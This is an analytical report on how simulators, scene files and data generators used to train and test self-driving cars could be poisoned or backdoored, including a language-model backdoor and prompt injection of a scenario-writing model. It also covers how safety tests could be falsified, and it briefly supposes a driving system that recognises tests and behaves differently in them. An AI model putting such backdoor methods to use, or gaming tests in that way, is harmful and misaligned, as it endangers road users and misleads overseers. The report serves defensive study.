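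*Mirage* (2026) describes an attack on lidar object detectors that a tampered mesh could reproduce. The attacker attaches a patch to chosen objects in a small number of training examples but leaves the labels and bounding boxes correct, a method called clean-label poisoning. The same patch on a real object is then meant to make the detector misclassify it. A simulator would supply the correct labels automatically. *MOBA* (2025) also targets lidar detectors, but its attacker changes labels as well as planting simulated triggers in a public dataset, then activates the backdoor with a physical object. Both attacks assume that the attacker edits a dataset. Adapting them to an asset library would take only a small change, but success would depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduced the patch and how many scenes used the object.

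*Bait and Switch* (2020) tested scene tampering on a driving task in CARLA. A simulated car drove around a town collecting images to retrain a model that reads traffic lights. The attacker changed the picture on a billboard near selected lights while the car gathered its data, and changed it again at test time. The study simulated an attack on a car that keeps learning from its surroundings, but someone who can edit a simulator's billboard textures could make the same change.

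An attacker can hide an object more subtly in a reconstructed scene. Many developers now build these scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as a large cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob can change colour with the viewing angle, so that a car's paintwork reflects light realistically. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) showed that an attacker can use this feature to hide textures that appear only from certain directions.

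*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to attack downloadable scenes. The attacker renders the scene from selected angles, alters those pictures with an image generator, and adjusts the blobs until the scene matches the altered pictures from those angles and looks unchanged from all other angles. The attacker needs only the scene file, not the original photographs or any knowledge of the victim's model. The attack took about 36 minutes per scene on one high-end processor.

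The researchers tested six object detectors on the tampered scenes. They counted an attack as successful when a detector recognised an object in the original scene but missed or misclassified it in the altered one. A stop sign disguised as a clock fooled the detectors in 58.6% of views, and one disguised as a football in 40.3%. A car disguised as grass fooled them in 65.4%, but the cameras looked down on it from 12 to 30 metres, as a drone would, rather than from another driver's position. Two published defences restored only 6.1% and 2.5% of the lost detections on average.

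These detectors were already trained when they were run on the scenes, and Hull and colleagues did not train a model on the altered images, so the experiment is evidence about testing. It is reasonable to expect some harm from training on pictures of a clock labelled "stop sign", but these results don't show how much. Someone who reviews a scene from the original route could also miss a change that appears only when the simulated car takes another route.

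An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the software is building the scene. *StealthAttack* (2025) adds a false object that is visible from one chosen viewpoint and is designed to leave every other view unchanged. *Poison-splat* (2024) alters the input photographs to make the reconstruction use far more computing power. Peak memory rose from 3.3 to 29.7 gigabytes in one small test scene, and by 11% to 65% in scenes of four real places. This could delay a competitor or run up a cloud bill, but it would not cause a car to learn anything false.

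Newer reconstruction software uses a trained network to turn a few photographs into a 3D scene in one pass. In *GhostSplat*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the weights of such networks. The attacker publishes the altered weights and later adds a faint pattern to the victim's input photographs. The pattern causes the network to insert or remove something, even in scenes the attacker has never seen. In the strongest tests, insertion succeeded in 96% of 200 unseen scenes and deletion in all 20. Photographs without the pattern never triggered the backdoor.

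The change looks the same from every angle, so comparing views doesn't reveal it. Deletion also increased the measured depth at the chosen spot by a median of 1,200%. A planner that used this depth could treat an occupied stretch of road as empty.

The danger to driving is well argued but has not been measured. Gao and colleagues tested no planner, and their scenes came from property tours and aerial footage. The network deleted whatever lay at a set point straight ahead of the first camera, so it would remove a rider only if the rider happened to be there. The attack failed more often when the photographs came from widely separated directions, so it may be less reliable with the several cameras on a self-driving car. The attacker also needs access to both the published weights and the victim's photographs.

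### Maps and scenario files

Changing a scenario file takes little skill. If someone lowers a delivery rider's speed from six metres per second to four, the simulator will render the slower ride correctly, and every frame will match its label. A model trained on many such scenes could learn to expect more time to brake for riders than it will really have.

The effect of a map change depends on how the developer makes the scenes. A hand-built simulator may draw the road from the map, so a shifted lane line moves in both the picture and the label, and the two still agree. In a reconstructed scene, the picture comes from a real recording, so the shifted line will disagree with the visible one. This makes the change easier to find, but it also teaches the model to match roads to maps incorrectly.

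The argument that such edits would harm a driving model is based on how simulators use these files, not on an attack on a car. Experiments outside driving make it plausible. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024) planted backdoors in neural networks for general path planning, using synthetic training data built on 10,000 maps. The result doesn't show how much damage a false lane or speed limit would do to a driving model.

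An ordinary training experiment suggests how much harm tampering with scenario files could do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VILTA*, trained a driving policy in CARLA on a mix of normal traffic and scenes in which another car did something dangerous. The policy crashed in 50% of difficult test runs when trained with one dangerous scene for every two normal ones, and in 27% when trained with one for every four. A person who could edit that ratio might therefore nearly double the crash rate without altering any scene. The exact size of the effect may not carry over, because the figures average only three training runs on one small town map and both policies crashed far too often for use on a road.

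Opening a scene or scenario file can also compromise the computer. CARLA users can write scenarios as Python scripts, which run with the permissions of whoever launches them. OpenUSD, the scene format used in NVIDIA's Omniverse platform, allows one file to pull in others and override their contents, so a reviewer who opens only the main file may miss a change. A flaw in the software that reads a mesh or map could let an attacker run code through a specially made 3D model and then change the simulator itself. A security team should check published vulnerability notices for the exact versions of its installed simulator and file-reading libraries.

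### Language models that write scenarios

Writing rare scenarios by hand is slow, and developers increasingly use language models to write them. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 turns map data into scripts for the traffic simulator SUMO. In VILTA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives an overhead picture of the scene along with the vehicles' positions and speeds, then edits a nearby car's path to create a near miss.

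These models may be open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads as data. Promptfoo's *VLM In-the-Loop Adversary*, an entry in a security vendor's database, lists VILTA as vulnerable. It describes an attacker inserting instructions into the vehicle data so that the model produces harmless traffic and the driving policy misses training on dangerous situations. The entry labels this "paper-reported", but the VILTA paper contains no attack, and its experiments measure only whether the method improves driving. Promptfoo argues that the system could fail this way, but the claim needs testing.

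There is only a weak argument that prompt injection threatens VILTA as Chen and colleagues built it. The vehicle data consists of numbers from the simulator and a manoeuvre type that fixed rules choose from a short list. To insert a sentence into this data, an attacker would already need to control the simulator or the code that connects it to the model, and could then change the traffic directly. Prompt injection is more plausible when a scenario writer reads text from outsiders, such as crash reports or street names in a map that volunteers can edit.

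After Gemini edits a path in VILTA, other software smooths it and makes sure that a car could physically drive it. Promptfoo is right that VILTA lacks a useful check that the scene is still dangerous after these steps, so a car that stayed out of the way could pass.

Such a change may do less harm than the database entry suggests. Chen and colleagues had Gemini write paths from scratch instead of editing existing ones, and the resulting traffic came no closer to the learner's car than ordinary traffic did. The policy trained on it crashed in 53% of difficult test runs, against 50% for the standard method, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Making the traffic harmless would waste the developer's effort but might barely change how the car drives.

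An attacker could do more damage by making the traffic respond selectively, as in Liu and colleagues' games, where the opponent helped the learner only after the learner gave the desired response. The injected instructions would have to make the language model do this consistently over thousands of scenes, which is much harder than getting it to produce one harmless path.

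## What a tampered generator passes on to the driving system

An attacker who cannot change a simulator's code may still be able to change what a generator learns. Ding and colleagues showed this for driving images in 2019, mainly with a network that removes raindrops from camera pictures. Such a network trains on pairs of photographs of the same view, with and without drops on the lens, and learns to turn the picture with drops into the clear one.

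The researchers pasted a red traffic light into the wet picture and a green one into the same spot in the dry picture. They altered 6.25% of the pairs, with five lights in each, which changed about 0.1% of the pixels in the training set. The trained network still removed raindrops about as well as one trained on unaltered pairs, but it also turned red lights green in street photographs from a different dataset. When the researchers pasted in speed limit signs instead, the network learned to change a 30 km/h sign to 80 km/h.

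In another version, the network recoloured the light only when a cartoon figure appeared in the picture. Half of the altered pairs contained the figure and a light that changed colour, and the other half contained no figure and a red light that stayed red. These counterexamples train the network to keep lights red when the figure is absent, which makes the backdoor hard to find in ordinary tests.

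The share of training data an attacker has to alter or add seems to vary widely with the task. Ding and colleagues altered 20% of the training pairs for a network that sharpens images. For a translation program, they added examples equal to only 0.03% of the training data, and the program then translated "Falling rock" into German as a speed limit of 100 km/h.

The study demonstrates these attacks but gives no success rate for the image networks. It scores how much closer the altered patch came to the attacker's picture. This score is hard to interpret for speed limits because a 30 sign already looks a lot like an 80.

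The raindrop network was meant to run in the car and clean up images before they reached the perception software. Synthetic data pipelines now use similar image-to-image models, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer, to change the weather in existing scenes. If such a model turned a red traffic light green while adding rain, the label "red" copied from the original scene would remain, and the downstream model would train on a green light labelled red. Ding and colleagues did not train a second model on their network's output, so they could not show whether the fault would carry over, but more recent studies have tested this.

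### When the attacker supplies the weights

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a developer downloads a diffusion model from an attacker and uses it to make training pictures.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker picks one class, such as aeroplanes, and adds a faint pattern to its images in the generator's training set, leaving the other classes and all the labels unchanged. The generator learns the pattern as part of what an aeroplane looks like. A developer who enters an ordinary prompt such as "airplane" then gets a good picture of an aeroplane with the pattern in it. A classifier trained on many such pictures learns to associate the pattern with aeroplanes. The attacker can later add the pattern to a picture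 of something else, and the classifier will tend to label it an aeroplane.

Lu and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. They trained a generator from scratch on the marked pictures, then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. When the mark was a simple repeating pattern, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Putting the same pattern directly into the classifier's real training data gave a success rate of 96.8%, so going through a generator did not weaken the attack.

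That was the best of five patterns. Three of the others had success rates of 97.7% or more when planted directly, but only 63% to 80% through the generator, because they depend on fine detail that it reproduced less faithfully. When the researchers marked only half of the chosen class, the generator learned to draw the simple pattern only some of the time, so the pattern's success rate fell to 76.3%. Direct poisoning at the equivalent rate reached 91.4%.

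Adding the poisoned synthetic pictures to the training data also slightly raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary tests, from 93.8% with real pictures alone to 94.2%. A developer who checked whether the downloaded generator was helping would have found that it was.

The attack worked less well on larger pictures. With ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, it succeeded 66.8% of the time with the simple pattern and 51.6% with a subtler one. Training a generator from scratch at this size takes hundreds of hours of processor time, so an attacker would probably fine-tune an existing one, which took about an hour. Lu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. When they simply fine-tuned it on marked pictures, the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time.

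The failure may have three causes. The model's earlier training makes new fine patterns hard to learn, its image compression discards small details, and its denoising steps tend to remove faint patterns as noise. An improved method uses a pattern that survives blurring and is the same in every picture, and adds terms to the training objective that keep the pattern in one class and out of the others. This raised the success rate to 46.5%, compared with 63.7% for the simple repeating pattern.

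The method worked only when the pattern stayed in one class. When the researchers removed the part that protected the other classes, the success rate dropped to 0.2%, because the pattern spread to pictures of every class and the classifier could no longer use it to tell them apart.

The 99.6% figure therefore applies to thumbnails and a generator built for the purpose. A developer who downloads a fine-tuned version of a large public model faces results closer to 46.5% and 63.7%, which would still be alarming for a road sign. Lu and colleagues also found that the attack worked when the classifier had only five real pictures of each class and 800 generated ones. This test most resembles rare driving events, where developers have little real data to dilute the synthetic data. The synthetic data also helped most in this test, raising ordinary accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

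*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a generator of traffic sign images. Many earlier attacks on diffusion models worked only if the attacker could choose the starting noise. That is unrealistic for a downloaded model, because the developer's own machine generates the noise. The generator in this study produces some bad images from ordinary random noise, so the attacker does not need to do anything after publishing the model.

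During training, the researchers tied the bad output to a small pattern in the noise that was present for only part of the denoising process. The developer's random noise will sometimes resemble the pattern closely enough to set off the backdoor. In one comparison on German signs, with the pattern present throughout denoising, a smaller pattern gave bad pictures about 15% of the time and a larger one about 1%. But when the pattern was present only early or midway through the process, larger patterns gave more bad pictures than smaller ones.

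The backdoor affects one class of sign, such as "stop". When the developer requests that class, the generator occasionally draws a sign with a bright coloured square on it, and the file gets the requested label. Pictures requested for other classes are almost always clean. The researchers tried three versions of the backdoor, which differ in which sign the generator draws under the square. They then trained a sign classifier on the generated pictures and tested it on real pictures with the square added.

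| What the generator sometimes draws | German signs | North American signs |
|---|---|---|
| Any other sign, with the square (all-to-one) | 98.5% (79.0%) | 86.9% (96.5%) |
| One particular other sign, with the square (one-to-one) | 80.3% (98.5%) | 100% (53.8%) |
| The requested sign, with the square (same-class) | 28.4% (17.6%) | 64.4% (28.6%) |

*Attack success rates in the classifier, as measured by Aiken and colleagues. Figures in brackets are for a faster way of running the generator, which developers are likely to prefer. The German signs come from the GTSRB dataset and the North American ones from CALISA, a new dataset of Canadian and US signs.*

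In the all-to-one version, the classifier should read any sign with the square on it as the chosen class. In the one-to-one version, the square should make it misread only one kind of sign. But the classifiers also misread other signs that carried the square, and Aiken and colleagues conclude that their method is not yet suitable for one-to-one attacks on a downstream model. The 100% in the table is therefore evidence that the square worked, but not that the attacker could control which signs it worked on.

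A plausible explanation is that the square is easier to learn than the combination of a square and a particular sign. The training set contained no other signs that carried the square and kept their correct labels. Ding and colleagues included similar counterexamples in their triggered attack, and Aiken and colleagues suggest something like them as future work.

In the all-to-one test on German signs, the attack needed very few bad pictures. The generator put the square in 6.2% of the pictures requested for the affected class. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of 43 classes, so if that rate held, about 62 of the 43,000 pictures (0.14%) carried the square. Even so, 98.5% of the attacks succeeded. The classifier still read 97.6% of ordinary signs correctly, compared with 98.2% for one trained on clean data.

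The attack would probably have less effect in a real pipeline. The experiment used tightly cropped signs and added the square with software, so it does not cover a sticker seen from a moving car in bad light. The training set was also entirely generated, whereas most developers would mix in real pictures. In the two more successful versions of the attack, the picture shows the wrong sign for its label, which a person could spot. The same-class version avoids that mismatch, but it was the least effective on both datasets.

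### When the attacker contributes training clips

An attacker who publishes a generator controls everything it learns. Someone who can only add clips to a developer's training data has much less control, but that may be enough. In the rider experiment by Shuai and colleagues, altered clips taught a world model to predict that a certain delivery rider would disappear.

The experiment used VaViM, an open-source world model, and VaVAM, a driving model that plans from VaViM's internal representation of what will happen next. Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned VaViM on the poisoned clips, froze it, and trained VaVAM on top of it with clean examples of good driving. VaVAM's training examples therefore contained no wrong paths, but VaViM represented the road ahead falsely, and VaVAM produced plans that were reasonable for that false road.

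The joint rate is the share of cases in which the rider vanished and the driving model also kept going. It was 12.5% for the clean model, 70.0% at a poison rate of 2.5%, and 86.2% at a poison rate of 5%. These figures are for test clips that showed the rider in all four observed frames, as the poisoned clips did. When the test set included clips with the rider in only some of those frames, the joint rate at 5% poisoning fell to 64.8%. A rider who comes out from behind a parked van at the last moment might therefore be less likely to trigger the backdoor.

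The attack also affected road users the attacker had not chosen. The joint rate was 24.6% for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle, both roughly double or more the clean model's rate for the intended rider. This looks like a milder form of the problem Aiken and colleagues had with their one-to-one attack. A backdoor planted through examples tends to spread to things that resemble the trigger.

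The size of the test set is unclear. The appendix lists 28 windows (short clips) for validating the attack at a 5% poison rate and 14 at 2.5%, but the reported rates do not correspond to whole numbers of windows out of either total. Eight of the nine main rates would fit a test set of 80, though the paper does not state that total. The exception is the driving model's 90.3% rate of unsafe plans at a 5% poison rate.

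This uncertainty probably does not threaten the main finding, because even with only 28 cases the difference would be about 24 failures against three or four. The decimal places, however, mean little. The researchers made 2,613 training windows from 1,500 edited frames, so the test windows may also overlap. If they do, they contain fewer separate scenes than their number suggests.

The paper counts a plan as unsafe if it continues forward when the reference action is to yield, which is a fairly crude definition. In the paper's illustration, the clean model avoids the rider by moving left, and it isn't clear how the rule would score a swerve that also carries the car forward. The experiment evaluated only planned paths, on one open-source system with one front camera. In a closed-loop test, the car might see the rider again a moment later and brake, or the backdoor might erase the rider again.

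In this test, the world model was part of the driving system. A developer could instead use the same poisoned model to generate training clips for a separate downstream model. Those clips would show certain riders fading out of the road, and if the labels came from the requested layout, some labels would mark a rider where the image showed empty road. A perception model might learn something harmful from this, but Shuai and colleagues did not test it.

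*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack meant to make a system perform badly overall, without a trigger. The victim is a robot controller that plans by trying out possible actions in its world model and choosing the best. It learned from a million recorded steps and is then fine-tuned on 5,000 new ones. Each step records a situation, an action and the situation that followed. The attacker may change only the situation that followed, in up to 10% of the steps.

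The attacker first searches for a harmful world model that stays close to the real one but leads the planner into poor choices. The attacker then adjusts the selected steps so that ordinary fine-tuning pushes the victim's model towards the harmful one. The adjustment aligns the average training gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's weights) with the gradient towards the harmful model. A further term keeps each change about as large as the model's normal prediction errors.

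Hu and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated robot tasks. A running four-legged robot had the largest relative drop, with its score falling by a quarter, from 637 to 478. A two-legged runner's score fell from 584 to 515, and another simulated animal's fell only from 838 to 806. The researchers chose settings that favoured small, inconspicuous changes and report that larger ones did more harm.

They also made random changes to the same share of the data. These changes lowered the score by more than twice as much as the carefully designed attack did in a pushing task, and did slightly more damage in a block-stacking task. In several other tasks the gap was small. The designed attack was clearly more damaging in only some tasks, including the running robots.

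In this study, access to the weights also allowed more damage than access to the data. When the researchers replaced the victim's world model with the harmful one, the four-legged runner's score fell to 270. Poisoning the fine-tuning data did less than half as much damage. The gap was much wider for the two-legged runner, which scored 189 with the replaced model.

Most of the tests assume that the attacker knows the victim model's weights, which is realistic when a developer starts from a published model. The attacker also edits the model's internal numerical description of each situation. Someone who could change only raw video would have to find images that produce the edited numbers, and Hu and colleagues have only preliminary results for a version of that problem. None of the tasks involved driving. A general loss of performance is more likely to show up in routine testing than a backdoor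 that activates only for one kind of rider.

### Poison in the control image

Developers often want more control than a text prompt gives. A ControlNet is an add-on for a diffusion model that makes the output follow a control image, such as an outline drawing or a map of distances. To make driving images, a simulator could draw the outlines of a street and the generator could fill in realistic surfaces and light.

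In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) hid a trigger in the control image. They put a small logo on some training pictures, extracted the outlines, and paired those outlines with one fixed explicit picture. The finished ControlNet followed ordinary outlines normally, but when the outlines included the logo, it tended to produce the explicit picture regardless of the prompt. The underlying diffusion model was unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the tampering.

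The training sets were small, with 1,000 pictures each. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the pictures, the attack succeeded in 74% to 100% of tests, depending on the type of picture and the version of Stable Diffusion. When they poisoned 1%, or ten pictures, it still succeeded in 64% to 98%. Oddly, for pictures of faces with the newer version, the attack succeeded more often at 1% poisoning (98%) than at 5% (74%). The study supports the claim that a few poisoned examples can be enough, but it used only 100 test pictures and its results varied too much to estimate precisely how many are needed.

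The backdoor had almost no effect when the user gave the control image little weight. Lowering that weight offers little protection in a driving pipeline, because developers reuse the requested layout as the label and need the picture to follow it closely.

An attacker who knew the pipeline could put the mark on a downloadable 3D model, so that it appeared in the outlines whenever the simulator drew that object. The poisoned ControlNet might then remove or replace the object in the finished picture. The attacker would have to upload both the mesh and the ControlNet successfully, and the developer would have to use both. Lapid and Dubin kept their logo in the same place in every picture, so it is uncertain whether a mark on a moving object would work. They used portraits and everyday objects, and did not test a downstream model.

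### Why ordinary poison often fails to spread

There is good evidence that a poisoned generator can produce fairly clean data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested this with language models. They poisoned one model, sent it a large set of ordinary questions, and collected the answers as training data for a second model. The poison worked well on the first model, where several backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time. But fewer than 0.5% of the collected answers contained the poison in every test except one, where the figure was 1.1%.

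Poisoning the first model does little to the model trained on its answers, mainly because few of the questions touch on the poisoned topic. One attack, for example, made the first model praise a particular politician, so it had an effect only when a question was about that politician. Liang and colleagues examined more than four million questions from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% in any set touched on a poisoned topic. They argue that poisoning even 40% of the first model's training data would not help the attacker, because the attacker does not choose the questions.

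The same reasoning applies to pictures. Let q be the share of requests that can bring out the poison, and r the share of those requests that produce a bad example. If the generator is clean the rest of the time, the share of poisoned examples in the generated data is

s = q × r

If generated data make up a fraction g of the training set, the poison rate for the downstream model is g × q × r. An attacker who supplies the generator can often raise r, while the developer sets q and g.

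For the language models, q was at most 0.24%, so s should be no higher than that even if every relevant question produced a bad answer. However, the 1.1% result shows that a model can occasionally bring up the poison unprompted. For a pattern tied to a class, q is very different, because someone building a training set for a classifier has to request every class, usually in equal numbers. An attacker with a list of the classes doesn't need to guess what the developer will ask for.

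| Generator | Requests that can bring out the poison (q) | Bad examples among them (r) | Share of generated data (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a poisoned topic | At most 0.24% | 100% at worst | At most 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10 generator with one class fully marked | 10% | Close to 100% | About 10% |
| German traffic signs, all-to-one | 2.3% | 6.2% | 0.14% |
| North American traffic signs, all-to-one | 2.5% | 18.4% | 0.46% |

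*Calculated from the figures of Liang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Aiken and colleagues. The value of r for CIFAR-10 assumes that the generator reproduced the pattern in nearly every picture of the marked class.*

For CIFAR-10, half of the training images were real, so the downstream poison rate was about 5%. That is as high as in many direct poisoning experiments, even though the attacker had no access to the developer's data.

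The German sign generator poisoned a smaller share of its output than the maximum for the language models, yet the attack still worked 98.5% of the time. A low overall share is therefore not reliable protection. All of the poisoned pictures carried the same label, and the square appeared almost nowhere else in the training set, so it predicted that label almost perfectly. A bright square is also very easy for a network to detect. A subtler mark would probably need more examples.

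The limit should apply more strongly to the rider attack if a developer used the poisoned world model to generate ordinary traffic. Riders in yellow helmets would rarely appear at the start of a clip, so q would be tiny. But q would be far larger for a developer who wanted several hundred variations of a night scene with an oncoming delivery rider, especially if the 3D model of the rider happened to match the trigger. Developers use generators to produce many examples of events that are rare on the road, so they may also produce many triggers that would otherwise be rare. An attacker could exploit this by choosing an event that every safety team wants to simulate.

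Liang and colleagues also got around the limit for language models. Their redesigned attack hides the unwanted text inside answers to unrelated questions, at points where many continuations are plausible. The poisoned model then repeats the text when answering all sorts of questions. In one test, poisoning 2% of the first model's training data led to unwanted text in 88% of the generated answers. The redesign often weakened the original backdoor. In a test where the trigger was meant to make the model refuse a request, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 58%, although mixing the two kinds of poisoned example brought it back to 100%.

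That approach would not work unchanged for the kind of image backdoor that Lu and colleagues studied. An unwanted sentence can do harm wherever it appears, but a hidden pattern works only if the classifier associates it with one class. When the pattern leaked into the other classes in their fine-tuning experiment, the success rate was almost zero.

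## How simulated safety tests can be falsified

If a car fails too many simulated tests, its developer can change the tests instead of the car. Someone who falsifies validation evidence only has to alter a list, a setting or a number, whereas a poisoning attack has no effect unless it survives training. The developer's own staff are best placed to do this, because they already have the access and a failed test can make them miss a launch date. Outsiders have less reason to, since a competitor would rather make a rival's car fail than help it pass.

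### Ways to make a weak system pass

The simplest method is to delete the scenarios that the car fails. A test engineer with write access to the test suite can mark them as invalid. Some really are invalid, because programs that search for dangerous situations often produce crashes that no driver could avoid. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated cars that ram the test car from the side or cut in when it has no room to stop. Deleting these scenarios is good practice, so an engineer who deletes fair ones can claim to be doing the same.

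A written rule makes the two easier to tell apart. Yang and colleagues calculate a "danger distance", the gap at which a crash is unavoidable even if the test car brakes as hard as it can with no reaction time. If the test car travels at speed v, the vehicle ahead travels at a lower speed u, and the maximum deceleration is a, their formula simplifies to

d = (v − u)² / 2a

If a test car is travelling at 15 metres per second, another vehicle cuts in at 10 metres per second, and the test car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the danger distance is about 1.6 metres. An auditor can recompute this distance for every deleted scenario, but should also check the inputs. Entering 4 for the braking instead of 8 doubles the distance to 3.1 metres, and every cut-in between 1.6 and 3.1 metres then counts as unavoidable.

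A developer can also avoid hard scenarios by using a weak search method. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, trained a program to change the weather, traffic and pedestrians until the car under test crashed. It produced 30% to 115% more collisions than an earlier program of the same kind. A driving system can therefore look much safer because its testers used a weaker search, even if they deleted no test data.

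Softening a scenario is harder to notice than deleting it, because the number of tests stays the same. Softening requires write access to the scenario files. Slowing the delivery rider from 6 metres per second to 4 could mislead a model in training, and it also makes a test easier. If the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and first detects the oncoming rider at 40 metres, it has 2.5 seconds before they meet instead of 2.2, which may be enough to turn a failure into a pass. An engineer might do this the night before a review to clear one persistent failure.

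A tester can falsify results without write access by choosing favourable random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a simulation, such as sensor noise or the moment a pedestrian steps out. Anyone who can launch a test can rerun a failed scenario with a new seed and keep the result if it passes. If the car fails a scenario half the time and the tester keeps the best of three runs, the recorded result is a failure only one time in eight. Engineers also rerun tests honestly when they suspect a glitch, and some simulators give different results even with the same seed, so people who choose favourable seeds may not think of it as cheating.

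A simulation engineer can make the virtual sensors too clean by turning down the noise or removing glare and raindrops. The car then detects the rider earlier in every night scene, although nobody has changed a scenario or a result. A company that sells sensor models might do the same, since customers prefer products that make their tests pass. But Phadke and colleagues listed missing sensor noise as a common weakness of synthetic lidar data, so an unrealistically clean sensor is weak evidence of fraud. The change history is stronger evidence, especially if it shows that someone removed noise.

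Loosening the pass criteria requires seniority more than technical access. If a safety manager cuts the required clearance from one metre to half a metre, a car that passes a rider at 0.8 metres no longer fails. Such a change can be justified, for example on narrow streets. It is more suspicious when the manager makes it after seeing the failures and lowers the requirement just enough to turn them into passes.

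Finally, someone who can write to the results database, or who drafts the summary for senior management, can report a pass that never happened. A manager who has promised investors a launch date has an obvious motive to do this. If the raw logs survive, this is the hardest of these methods to explain away.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 10,000 scenarios and the car fails 100 of them, a rate of 1%, which is above the 0.5% limit for release. Someone deletes 80 of the failed scenarios as "unrealistic", which leaves 20 failures in 9,920, or 0.2%. The remaining results are all genuine, so a reviewer could rerun all 9,920 scenarios and get the reported rate.

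Now suppose that before the first run, an outside body had drawn another 1,000 scenarios at random from the same source and kept them sealed. The car should fail about ten of these. If its true failure rate were 0.2%, the expected number would be two. The probability of k or more failures in n scenarios, when each fails with probability p, is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

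With n = 1,000, p = 0.002 and k = 10, this probability is about one in 20,000. An auditor who saw ten failures could be confident that the reported suite was easier than the sealed sample, but could not tell from the number alone who made it easier or why.

A more careful cheat would be harder to catch. Deleting only 51 failures leaves 49 in 9,949, or 0.49%, which is still under the limit. If that rate were true, a sealed sample of 1,000 would still contain ten or more failures about 3% of the time, and few auditors would accuse anyone on that basis. In a sample of 5,000, the car should fail about 50 scenarios, when only about 25 failures would be expected at the reported rate. The probability of that happening by chance is below one in 100,000. The outside body should choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest deletion that would get the car under the limit. A sample of 100 would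 be nearly useless, since a car with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 100 scenarios more than a third of the time.

### Fraud in physical tests

The car industry's two best-documented test frauds are the best available evidence of why a manufacturer's staff falsify official tests and how long they can continue, although neither fraud involved simulators.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold these cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, and said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Its engineers had been unable to design a diesel engine that met the American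 limits and that customers would want to buy. The fraud was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on real roads and found that they didn't match the laboratory results.

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, falsified safety tests for much longer. In December 2023, an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities in 25 kinds of test, the oldest dating from 1989. In some crash tests, staff had fired the airbags with a timer instead of letting the car's own sensors detect the collision. The committee mainly blamed extremely tight development schedules. The affair had started with a whistleblower. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models.

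Daihatsu's staff altered the test, much as someone might make a simulated scenario easier or a simulated sensor less noisy. Volkswagen instead designed its cars to recognise the test. A self-driving system could in principle do the same, because simulated images differ from real ones in small ways that a neural network can learn. It might then drive more cautiously in simulation than on the road, so the simulation results would be recorded accurately but would misrepresent how it drives on the road.

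Both frauds took place in physical tests, so a track test that the developer runs alone is not much better protected than a simulation. The cases don't show how common such fraud is, since only the discovered ones are known. The nearest example from the self-driving industry concerns a real crash. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted to giving federal investigators a false report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

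### What the rules require

European manufacturers can use simulation to help get a fully automated vehicle approved if they show the simulator is credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines credibility by five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the roads. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests, estimate the uncertainty, and add safety margins where needed. It documents all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority.

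These accuracy rules are designed for a manufacturer that wants the right answer but may be wrong about how good its simulator is. The manufacturer proposes how closely simulation and reality must agree and justifies that tolerance to the authority, so a generous tolerance could allow simulated sensors that produce unrealistically clean data.

Some of the record-keeping rules would also help an investigator. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulator that produced certification data and be able to trace each output to the version and settings that produced it. It must be able to exactly repeat any simulation that uses randomness. If it relies on outside products, it must explain why it trusts their quality and integrity. An authority that reran a stored test could discover that the result had been edited. But rerunning tests only checks the runs that the manufacturer chose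 to report. The credibility rules don't require the manufacturer to record abandoned runs or to keep records that it cannot alter.

The provisions most likely to catch deliberate tampering take decisions away from the manufacturer. The authority chooses which functions to test on a track and can add scenarios not on the published list. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation specifies. The authority may also audit the simulation records or run physical tests to check the whole simulator, but it doesn't have to. After approval, the manufacturer must show every year that the car's performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before launch. This could expose falsified evidence, but only after the cars have started carrying passengers.

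Under an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the authority now also sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios, but only for automated valet parking. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to loosen the criteria. The amendment left the rules on simulator credibility unchanged.

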